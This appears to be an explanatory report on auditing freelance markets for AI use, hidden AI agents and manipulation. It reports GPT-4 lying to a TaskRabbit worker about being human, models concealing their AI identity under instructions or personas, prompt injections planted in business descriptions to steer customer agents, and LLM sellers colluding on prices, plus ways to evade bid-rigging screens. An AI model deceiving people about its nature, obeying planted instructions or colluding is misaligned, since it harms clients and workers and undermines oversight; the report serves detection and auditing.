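The AI text scores 0.6 points higher in both columns, and the belief that AI wrote it lowers the score by 0.6 points in both rows. If every applicant is honest about using AI, the recruiter gives both kinds of letter a 6.0, and an auditor who looks only at those two cells will find no effect. An applicant who uses AI and hides it gets 6.6. *The Impact of AI-assistance on Recruitment Judgment*, a registered experiment with applicants for a research assistant's post at the University of Michigan, has a two-by-two design like this. No results seem to be public yet.

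### Choosing between a person and an agent

Of the three comparisons, only AI text against human text has been tested with ordinary clients in a real labour market. Experiments have measured the penalty for known AI use with real payments, but study participants acted as the clients. No experiment seems to have measured whether real clients would choose a person over an equally good AI agent.

The penalties people face for using AI are a poor guide to how clients choose between a person and an agent. An animator who admits to using a chatbot is still responsible for the work and can discuss changes. With an agent, the client may not know who would answer for a leaked file or a missed deadline. Clients also have reason to expect worse work from agents, since even the best model failed almost three in five of the Remote Labor Index projects. A client who rejects agents may therefore be making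 a reasonable guess about quality. To detect a preference for people as such, an experiment would have to hold price, samples, reliability and accountability constant.

### Why being human is not a protected trait

Discrimination law generally permits all these preferences in themselves. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US statute on employment discrimination, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and other statutes add traits such as age and disability. These laws concern how some people are treated compared with others, so being human can't define a protected group. An AI agent has no legal right to equal treatment, so a client may refuse to hire one. If an agent wins a job over all the human applicants, every group of people has a selection rate of zero, so the impact ratio can't be calculated.

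A preference about AI use can still cause disparate impact among the people who apply. Suppose a screener passes a share r₁ of applicants with AI-written letters and r₀ of those who write their own. If a share a of some group uses AI, the group's selection rate is

r₀ + a × (r₁ − r₀)

If 70% of men and 40% of women use AI to write their applications, a lenient screener that passes 60% of AI-written applications and 40% of the others would select 54% of men and 48% of women, an impact ratio of 0.89. A selective screener that passes 30% and 10% would select 24% of men and 18% of women, a ratio of 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold. AI-written applications have a 20-point advantage in both cases, but that advantage lowers the impact ratio more when few people pass.

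It isn't obvious which groups these preferences would disadvantage. If women use AI less than men, a screener that favours AI text will disadvantage women. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* argues that members of marginalised groups may turn to AI more because they fear others will judge them unfairly. If so, a client who penalises AI use would harm those groups. A ban on AI help could also affect disabled applicants who rely on it to write, some of whom may be entitled to an exception.

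An employer could try to defend the preference as relevant to the job. That defence might succeed for a copywriting job where the client wants original prose, but a screener's preference for chatbot phrasing has little to do with an animator's work. Freelancers face a further obstacle because Title VII protects employees and job applicants but generally doesn't cover independent contractors.

Penalising one sex more than the other for using AI is disparate treatment. Fortune (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 British adults who judged the same AI-made résumé under the name James or Emily. James's version had a 97% approval rating, while 76% of respondents rated Emily's as strong. Both versions involved AI, so these figures can't show whether people penalise women more for using it or would have rated Emily lower anyway. To find out, an auditor would need to test both names on human-written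 and AI-written versions. With real applicants, the auditor would first have to know who used AI, which ordinary hiring records seldom show.

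## How can an auditor find AI agents that pass as people?

To learn whether clients treat AI agents and people differently, an auditor has to know which bidders are agents, and some agents hide it. No known check identifies every hidden agent without also flagging some people. Many agents admit to being AI when asked, but a single line of instructions can stop most of them. Text detectors can find AI writing, but human freelancers also use AI to write. And if hidden agents are rare, even a detector that sounds accurate can flag as many people as agents.

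### Who is deceived, and about what?

Suppose the tree-care company hires an animator called Nora, whose profile shows a photograph and ten years of experience. The account may be run by an AI agent, in which case the company has mistaken an agent for a person and is paying for experience that nobody has. An agent that poses as a client deceives a human animator in the same way.

Nora may instead be a real animator who secretly gives the brief to an agent and delivers the result as her own. The company knows whom it hired and can hold her responsible, but it is wrong about who does the work. *Who Answered This Survey?*, an essay on opinion research, calls this delegation and points out that someone checking the data might flag the real person who delegates and miss hundreds of invented people. Whether delegation counts as deception depends on what Nora promised and what the platform requires.

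The worker may also be a skilled person using Nora's name, and the real Nora may not know about it. In a large case described in the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, North Korean IT workers posed as US residents and got jobs at more than 100 American companies. They used the stolen identities of at least 80 people, and the scheme brought in more than $5 million. Their American helpers ran "laptop farms", where employers' laptops sit in the United States while someone abroad operates them. In a related case, a Ukrainian man received a 60-month sentence for selling stolen identities that helped North Korean workers get jobs at 40 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

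A fraud like this can work without AI, since it depends mainly on a stolen name and a laptop in the right country. But AI can help impostors write fluent applications, keep up with the work, or disguise their face or voice on calls. An auditor who looks only for agents would miss these impostors, because a person is doing the job.

### Asking directly

The best-known case of an AI model passing as a person dates from 2023. In safety tests before GPT-4's release, researchers had the model recruit a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment. The researchers had set up the task and carried out the model's actions on the site, so the episode showed that a model could lie about being human, but not that it could hire people without help. Agents can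 now use such sites themselves.

The easiest test is still to ask the agent whether it is an AI, as the worker did. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures how well this works. The researchers gave 17 text models roles such as a bank's customer-service agent, with no instructions about whether to disclose that they were AI. They asked the models questions that people had written. When the question was direct, such as "Are you a bot?", GPT-4o clearly identified itself as AI 13% of the time, GPT-5.1 86% and Claude Haiku 4.5 92%. The lowest rate for any text model was 8%. Six speech models ranged from 10% to 57%. The researchers counted evasive answers as failures, so a low score doesn't mean that the model usually claimed to be human.

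The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model, so an auditor should ask in several ways. Ordinary clients may not ask at all. When the researchers invited about 750 people to find out whether they were talking to an AI, only 31% of the responses asked directly. Others asked things like "Are you married?" or suggested a video call.

An agent's principal can also tell it to hide that it is an AI. When the researchers added the instruction "Never say you are AI" to the best-performing models, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Suppose that 5% of bidders are agents with such instructions and that 15% of them admit it when asked. If a bidder denies being an AI, the chance that it is one falls only from 5% to 4.3%, so the auditor learns almost nothing from the denial. Laws that require AI systems to identify themselves help only if principals obey them.

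A freelance profile can have a similar effect even if no one tells the agent to hide that it is an AI, because the profile gives it a human career to describe. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, studied this with 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Diep gave the models professional personas, such as a neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience, and then asked how they had acquired their knowledge and what its limits were. Each question gave the model a natural opportunity to say it was an AI, without asking directly.

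| Instructions to the model | Replies that acknowledged being AI |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial advisor | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

Some models playing the neurosurgeon described a medical school and a residency. Each profession had only one set of instructions, so the differences between professions may come from the wording, since the neurosurgeon's instructions made grander claims than the financial advisor's. In a separate run, Diep added the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly", and the neurosurgeon's disclosure rate rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. A platform that controls part of an agent's instructions could add the more specific sentence, but an outside auditor can't.

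Consumer products tend to disclose more readily that they are AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) made 270 attempts to have browser agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity fill out a survey. Google's agent refused every time because the survey was for people. The other two completed it 63 times and disclosed their use of AI in 61 of those. Telling them to avoid detection made them less likely to finish the ordinary version of the survey. These agents had default settings, but anyone can build an agent with stricter instructions. Asking directly will therefore catch people who are careless about hiding their agents more often than people who are determined to hide them.

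### Test jobs, timing and text

An auditor could also post a small job and see who bids. The post might include a line that software can read but people can't see on the page, asking for an unusual word in the proposal. Xu and Malkin mention anecdotes of researchers doing this successfully in surveys, but didn't try it themselves. Nobody seems to have published error rates for such test jobs on a freelance site.

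Some false positives are predictable. A freelancer who pastes the post into a chatbot may return the unusual word even though she decides for herself whether to bid. A blind freelancer's screen reader may read the hidden line aloud, and she may follow it to be polite. Test jobs also waste honest bidders' time, so the auditor should hire someone and pay them for the work.

Platforms can look for suspicious behaviour in their own records. Xu and Malkin logged what 250 paid survey participants did on the page and found that repeated copying and pasting was the most useful sign of AI help. Speed was less useful. The participants they suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, but chance could explain the difference. A test based on how often people switched browser tabs was right about 80% of the time, but it missed many suspected AI users and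 flagged many other people.

Volume has a similar weakness as evidence. No one can write 200 tailored proposals in an hour, but a freelancer with an AI tool can approve that many, and an agent can work slowly. One research team suggested that unusual response times in its data came from bots on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the team accepted a critic's demonstration that the patterns were not enough to show that bots were responsible.

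The best text detectors have become good at recognising AI writing. Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 495 passages that people had written before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero and Pangram flagged none of them as AI, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%, according to The Decoder. All three missed less than 1% of plain AI text but did much worse when a model imitated a particular author's style.

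Free tools can be far less reliable. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago brief on a study that included résumés, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human texts. In that study, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. The commercial tools also lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, and some bids are that short.

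Even a detector with a low error rate can wrongly flag someone who writes many bids. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found a higher false positive rate per applicant, counting anyone with at least one flagged essay, than per essay. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of texts at random, a freelancer who sends 40 proposals has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. In practice errors are unlikely to be random, so a few people may be flagged repeatedly because of their writing style.

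Even a perfect text detector would flag Nora for using a chatbot to write her cover letter, and it would clear an agent that submitted an old letter written by a person.

### Live interviews and identity checks

In a live interview, the client can ask Nora to share her screen, open one of her samples and change the timing of a scene. This should be easy for someone who made the sample, and a written bid can't test it. Voice alone is weaker evidence, because listeners in a study cited by *RealityTest* correctly identified AI-generated speech only about 60% of the time.

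There seem to be no published error rates for live interviews with freelancers. The nearest figures come from *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026), which compared online participants with AI agents and people in a laboratory. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), 98% of the participants from Prolific passed a video attention check, compared with 17% of agents. Agents are improving quickly at tasks like this, so their pass rate may rise.

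An identity check makes it harder to invent a person, but the North Korean workers used the identities of real people. A valid document doesn't prove that it belongs to the person presenting it. Comparing the document with a live face helps more than checking the document alone. After guilty pleas in the North Korean cases, an FBI official asked companies to vet remote workers better, according to the Justice Department.

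Interviews and identity checks don't show who will do the work afterwards, because Nora could pass both and then give the project to an agent. To find out, the client would have to see the work develop, for example through early sketches, saved versions or a short call about a revision. An agent may be able to produce sketches too, but a person who has done none of the work will struggle to explain why a scene changed.

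### Why half the flags can be wrong

Suppose that hidden agents send 50 of every 1,000 bids on a platform. A detector catches 90% of agents' bids and wrongly flags 5% of people's. It will flag 45 bids from agents and about 47 from people, so only 49% of its flags are right. In general, if agents send a share p of bids, and the detector flags a share s of agents' bids and a share f of people's, the share of flags that are right is

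p × s ÷ [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

The result depends heavily on how common agents are, which the auditor usually doesn't know. The table assumes the detector catches 90% of agents' bids.

| Share of bids from hidden agents | Flags that are right if 5% of people's bids are flagged | Flags that are right if 0.5% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 65% |
| 5% | 49% | 90% |
| 20% | 82% | 98% |

Reducing false positives raises the share of correct flags much more than catching the last few agents does. If agents submitted 5% of bids, and a detector caught all of them but also flagged 5% of people's bids, only 51% of its flags would be correct.

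A second check can also help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, 94% of the bids that both checks flag will come from agents, though both will flag only 81% of agents' bids. The mistakes of two text detectors are related, because a writing style that misleads one may well mislead the other. The mistakes are less closely related when a live demonstration follows a text detector.

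An auditor who only wants to know how many agents there are doesn't have to identify them. If the detector flags a share q of all bids, the estimated share from agents is

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the example, the detector flags 9.25% of bids, and (9.25 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) gives the correct 5%. But a small error in f can change the estimate a lot. If the detector flags 8% of people's bids rather than 5%, the same 9.25% implies that agents send only 1.5% of bids. The auditor therefore needs to measure f on bids from people whose identity and methods are known, and who resemble the people on the platform. The auditor could estimate s by submitting bids from its own agents, though agents that other people have built to hide may be harder to catch.

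### Hidden agents in paid online panels

The best evidence on how many agents pass as people comes from online survey panels, which pay people small sums to answer questionnaires. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent to test whether the panels' usual safeguards would stop it. The respondent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, took on a new age, education and income each time it took a survey, and remembered its earlier answers.

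Westwood gave an AI agent 20 standard attention checks, 300 times each. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of requests that would have revealed unusual ability, such as writing computer code in Fortran. When instructed to type the number 17 if it was a person and the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, the agent typed 17 every time.

This proved that an agent could pass the tests, but it didn't show that agents were taking many surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up an account on a panel that tracks identities, devices and behaviour over time. They also object that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody could check the result independently. One of these critics works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

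Later studies tried to count agents on real panels and got different results. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and in at most 1% on the other platforms. The flagged responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of language models.

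Prolific funded that study and supplied the detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that, in a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome and had not let outside researchers examine the tool. The low counts on most platforms suggest that the detector rarely flags people. How many agents it misses is less certain, because it was tried on only five kinds. If no errors occur in n trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For the 125 agent surveys, that is 2.4%, and the rate could be much higher for agents unlike those five kinds.

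*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform. Only 2.4% of people the researchers tested in person failed. If people online fail at the same rate and the tests catch every agent, the formula above implies that agents made up between 4% and 40% of participants. But people who answer surveys at home may be distracted or get help from a chatbot. If this makes them fail more often than people tested in person, these estimates are too high.

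The panel company CloudResearch has since detected fully autonomous agents in its own traffic. Robinson reports in *The Bots Have Arrived* that they made up less than 0.1% and that most were easy to catch, though a handful were impressive. The company could count only the agents it noticed, so the true share may be higher.

On some sites, people who use AI to answer surveys are much more common than AI agents. Xu and Malkin suspected AI help in 8% of responses to their basic survey on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk, and found no sign of browser agents on either. They collected those responses in July and August 2025, before such agents were widely available. None of the Prolific participants admitted to using AI, though the researchers told them that admitting it would not affect their pay.

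Fully autonomous agents were therefore probably rare on most well-run panels in early 2026, but the share on any particular site could be much higher. These figures don't carry over directly to freelance work, and no comparable count exists for a freelance platform. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for a short survey, whereas the median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200, so an agent can earn much more from a freelance project. But it also needs a work history and good ratings to compete, and those take time to build or fake.

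### The cost of false accusations

A survey respondent who is wrongly flagged usually loses a dollar or two, but a freelancer can lose a livelihood. Gizmodo interviewed a writer, Mark, whose client of three years told him that his latest article had scored a 95% likelihood of being AI-generated. Mark sent the client the timestamped document he had drafted it in, but the relationship still ended, and he said he lost 90% of his income. The client may have taken the score to mean that Mark was 95% likely to have cheated. As the base-rate example shows, that probability also depends on how many writers cheat and how often the tool wrongly flags honest ones.

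AI-text detectors are much more likely to wrongly flag people writing in a second language than native speakers. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study that tested seven detectors on English essays by Chinese students. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays as AI-generated, while the detectors rarely misclassified native speakers' texts. People writing in a second language often use simpler and more predictable wording, which some detectors treat as a sign of AI.

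Newer commercial tools may be fairer. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a report by the detection company Turnitin that its own tool showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words. Many freelance proposals are shorter than that. The paper also cites anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI writing.

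A low average error rate can hide this problem. Suppose a fifth of the people bidding on a platform write in a second language, and a detector wrongly flags 17% of them but only 2% of everyone else. Its overall false-positive rate is 5%, as in the earlier example, but second-language writers make up 68% of the people it wrongly flags. An impact ratio would miss the disparity too, because the detector clears 83% of second-language writers and 98% of the others, and the resulting ratio of 0.85 passes the four-fifths rule. An auditor has to compare the two groups' false-positive rates directly.

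Behavioural checks can also mistake people for bots. The researcher Leib Litman investigated survey responses that looked like they came from bots and found that they came from people abroad who spoke little or no English, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Those people were often ineligible for the surveys they took, but a freelancer with weak English may be fully entitled to bid for a contract.

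A platform can limit the harm by investigating a flag before acting on it. Before it suspends Nora, it could let her show her saved drafts or edit a sample on a call, and have a person who doesn't know the detector's score judge the result. At perhaps half an hour per case, reviewing the 92 or so flags in the example with 1,000 bids would take about 46 hours, and the reviewers could clear most of the roughly 47 flagged bids that came from people.

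## How can market manipulation by AI agents be detected?

An auditor can look for manipulation in patterns of bids and ratings and in the text of proposals. Many warning signs also have innocent causes, especially when rival bidders use the same AI model. Most of the evidence on how agents behave in markets comes from simulations, and the best-known tests for rigged bids come from research on procurement by human firms.

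### Hard competition or manipulation?

An agent might offer to animate the tree-care advertisement for $40, four seconds after the job appears. Bidding quickly is legal, and low prices are illegal only in rare cases, such as when a dominant firm sells at a loss to drive out its rivals.

If three animators agree that one will bid $230 and the other two will bid more, they are rigging the bids, which is a crime in the United States even if agents send the bids. A 2024 rule from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, bans buying and selling fake consumer reviews, though it may not cover ratings that one business gives another. A person who runs several accounts under different names usually breaks the platform's rules, and may commit fraud if clients lose money. The law is less clear on hidden instructions in a proposal for a screener to rank it first.

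Antitrust law has a gap that matters for AI agents. It generally punishes agreements between sellers, so two sellers who separately decide not to undercut each other have usually broken no law, even if clients pay more.

### A simulated market of AI freelancers

To study how agents compete for work, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built AI-Work, a simulated freelance market. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. A formula takes the place of the clients. Apart from a random element, it scores each bid as

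q^0.6 × (1 ÷ x)^0.4

where q is the agent's reputation for that type of work, from 0 to 1, and x is its bid as a share of the posted budget. An agent with a reputation of 0.8 might bid the full budget. A rival with a reputation of 0.6 can match its score by bidding (0.6 ÷ 0.8)^1.5, or 65% of the budget.

When Chiu and colleagues showed agents the winning prices from the previous round, the agents undercut one another. Across many versions of the market, winning bids late in the simulation averaged 61% of the budget with prices shown and 71% with prices hidden. Agents also tended to train less when they could see prices, though this effect was weaker and depended on how the reputation system worked. Tying pay to the quality of the work roughly doubled clients' average benefit.

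The most successful model, GPT-OSS-120B, won 15% of the market, and its winning bids averaged 55% of the budget. The agent was simply bidding to earn money under the market's rules, but an auditor who saw only those prices might suspect it of trying to drive out competitors.

A few accounts can also dominate without cheating, because an AI agent can do several jobs at once. Chiu and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets an equal share and approaches 1 when one participant gets everything. It fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64 types, because agents had a separate reputation for each type and could find their own niches. The agents in this test acted at random, so the drop comes from the structure of the market, not from a language model's strategy.

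The AI-Work simulation contains no people. A human animator has rent to pay and may leave the platform when prices fall, while a simulated agent has no minimum wage it needs to earn. Human clients may pay more for someone they can call, or stop trusting ratings after a bad experience. The simulation also leaves out disputes over finished work, private messages between agents and attempts to game the ratings. It can show how a platform's rules raise or lower prices, but not how often agents would cheat or what would happen to people who compete with them.

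### False claims and planted instructions

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested some dishonest tactics in a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, where agents acting for customers choose among agents acting for restaurants or contractors. Some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards, made-up customer reviews or warnings about rivals. Others planted text that imitated a system instruction. One version told customers' agents always to choose that business, and a stronger version imitated an emergency alert about its competitors.

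The results depended heavily on the customer's model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every manipulation attempt, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat vulnerable to the fake emergency alert. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to a business that had planted instructions. Invented awards and reviews also fooled the small models especially easily. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better, but a client who wants a cheap screener may still use a weak model.

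The made-up reviews appeared in the business's own description, so the experiment tested whether agents believe unsupported claims. It provides little evidence about whether a group of accounts could corrupt the ratings that a platform collects itself.

Honest businesses could gain a large advantage too, by answering quickly. Customers' agents chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and seldom chose the third. GPT-4.1, at the low end of that range, chose the third 13% of the time. If clients' agents on a freelance platform behave this way, a fast bidder can beat a better one without manipulation. An auditor can test for this by sending a client's agent the same offers in random order.

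An auditor can find planted instructions by comparing what a person sees with what the software reads. White letters on a white background, for example, appear in the text a program extracts from a proposal but not in an image of the page. Some hidden text is harmless, such as image descriptions for blind readers, so a person should check it before the platform punishes anyone.

An auditor who finds a planted instruction still has to test whether it worked. As in a correspondence audit, the auditor can submit the same proposal repeatedly, with and without the instruction. If the screener shortlists the proposal 20% of the time without the instruction and 60% of the time with it, about 20 runs of each version will usually be enough to detect the effect, according to the formula for callback gaps. The auditor can repeat the test with other proposals to learn whether the screener is vulnerable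 in general.

### Do AI agents collude on prices?

The best-known experiments are in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two agents running on GPT-4 sold competing products for 300 rounds. In each round, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't suggest cooperation. The agents could not talk to each other, and nobody told them that the rival was software.

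The AI sellers consistently settled on prices above the competitive level, the price at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. Prices were highest when the instructions only repeated the importance of profit, and lower when they mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. The effect persists in newer models. In February 2026, two GPT-5.2 agents charged an average of 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

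The agents seem to set high prices partly to avoid a price war. Each agent wrote notes for itself to use in the next round. When Fish and colleagues replaced those notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, and these cuts faded over several rounds. Such retaliation makes undercutting less attractive.

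Agents that act for clients could hold pay down in a similar way. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid against each other to buy the same item, much as two clients might compete to hire one animator. Competition should push the bids up to the item's full value. Judging by the agents' average profits, the winning bid was about 23% below that value when the instructions stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, and about 1% below when they stressed that higher bids win more often. The wording of a client's instructions could therefore affect what a freelancer earns, even if the client did not intend to collude.

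Collusion is much less stable when sellers differ or there are many of them. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran a similar pricing game with versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents that value long-run profit | 22% |
| One that values long-run profit, one that wants profit now | 10% |
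| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three agents that value long-run profit | 36% |
| Four such agents | 11% |
| Five such agents | 3% |

A freelance job usually attracts more bidders than that. Galdin and Silbert (2025) estimate in *Making Talk Cheap* that employers on Freelancer.com recently considered about 17 applications for each coding job. The bidders also change from job to job, while the agents in these experiments faced the same rivals for hundreds of rounds. Collusion without communication therefore seems unlikely on a typical job. It is more plausible in a narrow speciality where the same few agents repeatedly bid against each other.

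Publishing prices can lower them when many sellers compete and raise them when there are only two. In AI-Work, where many agents competed, it led to undercutting. Keppo and colleagues found that with only two sellers, prices were higher when each could see the other's past prices, since each could then notice and punish a cut. A platform deciding whether to reveal winning bids should look at how many serious bidders each type of job attracts.

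Asking an agent whether it colludes is a poor test. In October 2024, ChatGPT told Fish and colleagues that it would not help them collude, although a GPT-4 model had done something very similar in their experiment. Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and concluded that reading an agent's reasoning is more informative but not enough by itself. An auditor with access to the agents can instead copy them into a test market, force one to cut its price, and watch the others. If the others cut their prices briefly and then return to a high price, they are behaving as colluding sellers would.

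A firm may find it hard to blame its software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who told a 2026 conference that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### How to screen bids for a cartel

Outside auditors rarely have copies of the agents, but they may have records of bids. In a simple bid-rigging scheme, the members choose a winner and the others submit higher bids that they intend to lose. Because the members coordinate, their bids often lie unusually close together. The usual measure of this is the coefficient of variation, which *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) defines as

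CV = standard deviation of the bids ÷ average bid

*On suspicious tracks* (2023), a study of railway contracts, found that the coefficient of variation of bids, which measures their spread relative to their average, was highly predictive of a possible cartel. Several earlier studies that the paper cites found that this measure falls while a cartel is active.

Other screens look at the gap between the two lowest bids. Members of a cartel may keep the losing bids well above the chosen winner's, so that the client doesn't pick the wrong one. An auditor can divide that gap by the average gap between neighbouring bids. Here are three invented jobs with five bids each:

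| Bidders | Bids | Average | CV | Lowest gap ÷ average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent animators | $140, $170, $200, $220, $270 | $200 | 25% | 0.9 |
| A cartel | $230, $248, $250, $254, $258 | $248 | 4% | 2.6 |
| Independent bidders using one AI model | $192, $196, $200, $203, $209 | $200 | 3% | 0.9 |

The cartel's bids average $248 with a standard deviation of $10.80, so their coefficient of variation (CV) is about 4%. The two lowest bids are $18 apart, about 2.6 times the average gap of $7 between neighbouring bids. Both results look suspicious.

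A cartel that knows about these screens can avoid them. If its members bid $230, $260, $300, $350 and $410, the CV is 23% and the ratio is 0.7, and neither would look suspicious. Spreading out the losing bids costs nothing, and an agent could do it automatically. A normal result is therefore weak evidence that bidders aren't colluding.

A cartel may also include only some of the bidders, and the honest bids then hide the pattern. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) deals with this by running the screens on groups of three bidders. But a job with 17 bidders has 680 such groups, so if the screen wrongly flags 1% of them, it will produce about seven false alarms on each job of that size. The auditor should follow the same three bidders across many jobs before suspecting them.

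### Can a shared model look like a cartel?

In the table, the bidders who used the same AI model had an even lower CV than the cartel, though they had no contact with one another. This can easily happen because the CV measures how much bids differ, and bidders who rely on the same adviser submit more similar bids.

Suppose bids on a job average $200. Different models' estimates of the right price have a standard deviation of $40, and differences between the bidders themselves, such as their costs and instructions, add an independent $10. If every bidder uses a different model, the standard deviation of the bids is

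√(40² + 10²) = $41

and the CV is about 21%. If they all use one model, its estimate moves every bid up or down together. Only the $10 remains, and the CV falls to 5%. An auditor who treats anything below 10% as suspicious would flag these honest bidders on most jobs. Other things can pull honest bids together too, such as a budget in the job post or a price that the platform suggests.

The auditor can measure how similar bids would be without collusion. She gives the job post to several popular models many times, with different freelancer profiles but no information about other bidders, and calculates the coefficient of variation (CV) of the prices they propose. Suppose bids from a single model have a CV of 5% and average $200. The cartel's CV of 4% is then unremarkable, but its average bid of $248 still needs an explanation. No one seems to have published such a baseline for freelance jobs,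 so a threshold taken from railway contracts could be badly wrong.

Records of who wins can help to distinguish collusion from similar pricing by bidders that share a model. A cartel has to divide the work among its members, and some do it by taking turns. If five jobs go at random to five equally strong bidders, the chance that each bidder wins exactly once is 5! ÷ 5⁵, or about 4%. The chance of this happening in four consecutive sets of five jobs is about two in a million. Sharing a model explains why bidders' prices are similar, but it doesn't explain why they win in such regular turns.

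Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up the market, so that they rarely bid on the same job. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms run by language models did this without communicating. A low-variance screen would miss market division, because there may be only one serious bid to examine. An auditor would have to look for capable bidders who stopped applying for a type of work when a particular rival was active. Honest specialisation can look the same, and Chiu and colleagues treated specialisation as a healthy result.

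Using the same model as a competitor is not in itself an agreement to collude, but the reason for choosing it matters. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm's warning against adopting a pricing tool with the understanding that rivals will also use it and that it will help stabilise prices. Messages between the people who chose the tool may therefore be better evidence of such an agreement than the bids.

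### Duplicate accounts and bought ratings

One person who runs five AI agents under five names can submit the same bids for an animation job as a cartel would, without colluding with anyone. The client thinks five animators are competing. To detect this, an auditor has to find out whether the accounts have the same owner, which is a separate question from whether each bidder is an agent.

Platforms hold the most useful records. Two accounts that send their earnings to the same bank account are probably connected. A shared internet address is weaker evidence, because flatmates, colleagues and people in the same café can share one, and similar working hours are weaker still.

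Even a very accurate test for linked accounts can produce many false links when there are many accounts to compare. Fifty thousand freelancers form about 1.25 billion pairs, so a test that wrongly links only one pair in a million will produce about 1,250 false links. The auditor will do better to start with a small group of accounts that behave suspiciously, such as those that always bid on the same jobs, and then look for several unrelated clues that they are linked.

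Similar wording used to be a good clue that one operator ran several accounts. Galdin and Silbert treated a proposal as copied if it differed by less than 4% from another by the same worker, and an auditor could compare proposals from different accounts in the same way. But an agent can reword every proposal, and two strangers who use the same chatbot may send similar ones. Similar wording is now more useful for choosing accounts to investigate than for proving that one operator runs them.

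Fake ratings are attractive because they can be cheap. If a platform keeps 10% of each payment, a fake $5 contract between two accounts with the same owner costs 50 cents. Chiu and colleagues didn't simulate this kind of fraud, but their formulas give an idea of what it could be worth. In one version of AI-Work, the reputation is

(r + a) ÷ (r + s + 1)

where r adds up good performance, s adds up poor performance, and a is the starting reputation of a newcomer. Both totals shrink by 15% before each new result. If a is 0.5, five perfect fake jobs raise the reputation to 0.89. Under the scoring rule, the account could then charge 2.4 times as much as an honest newcomer and get the same score. After five real jobs with a performance of 0.5, the reputation would fall back to 0.63, so letting old ratings fade limits the damage.

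An auditor can look for bought ratings by drawing a network in which each contract links a client to a freelancer. Suppose ten accounts have both hired and worked, and 40 of the 50 contracts they commissioned went to others in the group. If they had chosen at random among 1,000 suitable animators, we would expect fewer than one of the 50 contracts to go to someone in the group. Random choice is too simple a comparison, because people do rehire those they trust. But on Freelancer.com, more than 99.9% of the applications that Galdin and Silbert studied came from workers who had never worked for that employer, so repeated dealings within a small group would stand out there. That figure may miss some rehiring, because employers may rehire someone without a public post.

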